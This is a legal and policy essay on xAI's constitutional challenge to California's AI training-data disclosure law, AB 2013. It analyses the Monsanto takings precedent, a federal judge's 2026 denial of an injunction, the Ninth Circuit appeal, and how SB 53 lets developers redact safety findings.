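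The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the sources and sizes of xAI's datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are property protected by this rule. A competitor that knew them could see what its own training lacked and fill the gap. Owning a secret means being able to keep it from others, so a law that forces the owner to publish it destroys the property.

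xAI offered two routes to the same conclusion. On the first, forced publication is always a taking, just as it would be if the state seized a piece of land. On the second, a court weighs how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested, and what kind of action the government took. xAI wrote that it had started investing in its data in early 2023, a year before legislators introduced the bill, and had expected state and federal law to protect its secrets. It added that ordinary customers lack the expertise to use the information, so the law mainly benefits competitors.

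The argument about benefits has some force, since an engineer at a rival company can learn more from a description of a dataset than a customer can. But the law requires only a high-level summary, and a summary too general to help customers may not help competitors much either. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted that the summaries OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted were fairly general, especially OpenAI's. If California accepts those, xAI will have trouble showing that compliance would reveal anything valuable. As of January 2026, the attorney general had neither issued guidance on how much detail the law requires nor tried to enforce it.

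### What the Monsanto case decided

The leading case on forced disclosure of trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1984. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its research on their safety, which had cost more than $23.6 million. The law allowed the agency to publish some of the data and to use it when judging competitors' applications. Monsanto argued that both practices took its property.

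The court agreed that a trade secret can be property, and that a company loses that property when others learn the secret. Whether a disclosure was a taking depended on what the law had guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each piece of research, and the court reached three different answers.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
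| Before 22 October 1972 | No specific promise of confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Limited protection, with advance notice that the agency could publish health and safety data | No |

In the middle period, the government explicitly promised confidentiality, and Monsanto relied on that promise. After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and could decide whether selling a pesticide was worth revealing the data, which the court considered a fair exchange.

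Two other parts of the decision weaken xAI's case. Monsanto had complained, as xAI does now, that the law helped its competitors, but the court held that a law can serve the public even if competitors benefit first. The court also refused to block the disclosures, because Monsanto could claim compensation from the federal government afterwards. xAI replies that California has no way of compensating it, so a court should block the law.

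The decision helps xAI most with its older models. When xAI gathered the data for its first model, it had no warning that California would require a summary, and it cannot now undo that model's release. Sokhansanj thinks the law's retroactive application could strengthen xAI's claim for this reason. But California had not promised AI companies confidentiality either, so xAI's position in 2023 resembles Monsanto's before 1972 at least as much as Monsanto's in the middle period. xAI's claim looks weak for any model it has developed since Newsom signed the law in September 2024, because it already knew the terms.

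Monsanto gave its data to an agency in return for permission to sell a product, whereas xAI never gave California anything. A court might therefore require stronger reasons for making xAI publish. xAI's motion cited a 2002 decision on a Massachusetts law about tobacco ingredients, in which a federal appeals court held that a state needs more than "a possible beneficial effect" to destroy valuable trade secrets completely.

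The Monsanto decision also limits what a company can call a trade secret. The court explained in a footnote that a secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. If the published data showed that a pesticide was harmful and customers stopped buying it, the lost sales would not be a taking. By the same reasoning, a state that made a developer publish evidence that its model was dangerous would not owe the developer compensation for lost customers.

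### Why the judge refused to block the law

On 4 March 2026, Jesus Bernal, a federal judge in California, denied xAI's request to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he let the company sue because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but found none of xAI's claims likely to succeed.

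On property, Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general. It had not claimed that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it had acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap. Courts in the region require an owner to describe a secret precisely enough to distinguish it from common industry knowledge. xAI can still do this later in the case, and courts often let companies submit such evidence under seal.

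xAI's free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, even when they only have to state facts. If a law compels ordinary speech, it usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. If it compels commercial speech, the state needs to show only that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, while California argued that the law gives consumers information about a product they may use.

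Bernal sided with the state. He gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on its medical answers, and wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information. He also rejected xAI's argument that the law was too vague, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim, if the evidence showed that the summaries were of little use or that the law demanded more than it needed to.

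These summaries vary in usefulness. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, learned from one of her drawings. A summary might tell her which dataset to check and when the company collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. The CAIDP's page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) argues for the law on safety grounds. Removing certain data from training is probably the best protection against a model that helps people make biological or chemical weapons, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company has done this without some information about its data. A high-level summary would at most include the company's claim that it removed the data.

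### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July California told the court that the law advanced "an important governmental interest" in informing the public, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported. The free-speech organisation behind the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page supported the state, arguing that large technology companies control what people can learn about systems they use every day.

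While the appeal was pending, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California laws that make companies publish information about climate change. On 9 November, a divided court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). It found the state probably could not require them to report the emissions of suppliers and customers, because these had too little to do with the companies' own business. It also objected to a requirement to publish climate-related financial risks, because this forced companies to make predictive and subjective judgements.

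A summary of training data resembles the kind of disclosure the court allowed, since it is mostly facts about the company's own product. Nine days later, a panel heard xAI's appeal. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. By 28 November the court had not published a decision. If xAI loses, it can continue its lawsuit before Bernal, because the appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law in the meantime.

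SB 53 may be more vulnerable to the climate ruling than the law xAI is challenging. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it releases a model, and such an assessment is a prediction that depends heavily on judgement. A developer could argue that the summary resembles the climate-risk reports. California could answer that the developer chooses its own methods and that buyers need to know whether a product is dangerous. The confidential summaries are probably safer from this challenge, because the courts have treated reports to a government differently from requirements to make statements to the public.

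### What rivals can still learn

These laws still let developers keep almost all their secrets from rivals. If a company uses a model only internally, SB 53 does not require it to tell the public that the model exists. When the company releases the model, rivals get a summary of its risk tests, which the leading developers were mostly publishing already. Rivals learn nothing about the training method unless the company volunteers it. Even under AB 2013, the only one of these American laws that requires information about how developers build their models, OpenAI and Anthropic have so far published general summaries.

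Rivals may learn a little more from the state's own reports. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on safety incidents that omits companies' names and trade secrets. So few companies train frontier models that readers may be able to guess which one a report describes. Rivals can also infer from a marked redaction, but not from silence, that the company has something it considers worth hiding, though they can't tell what it is.

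SB 53 lets a developer decide for itself what to redact, and the public loses more from this arrangement than rivals gain. A developer has a good claim to redact the computing power it used or the design of its monitoring system, because a competitor or an attacker could exploit either. Its claim to redact a bad safety result is much weaker. The developer may benefit from hiding that result, but mainly because customers and officials won't see it, and under the Monsanto footnote, losing customers who learn that a product is dangerous is not the loss of a trade secret. An improper redaction could easily go unnoticed for the five years the company has to keep the original.

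California may also find it hard to publish the confidential summaries later. It has promised developers that the summaries will be exempt from the public records law, much as the federal government promised Monsanto confidentiality between 1972 and 1978. If legislators ended that exemption and the state published summaries it had already received, any developer whose trade secrets were disclosed could claim compensation. The state would have a stronger legal position if it announced the change in advance and applied it only to future reports.
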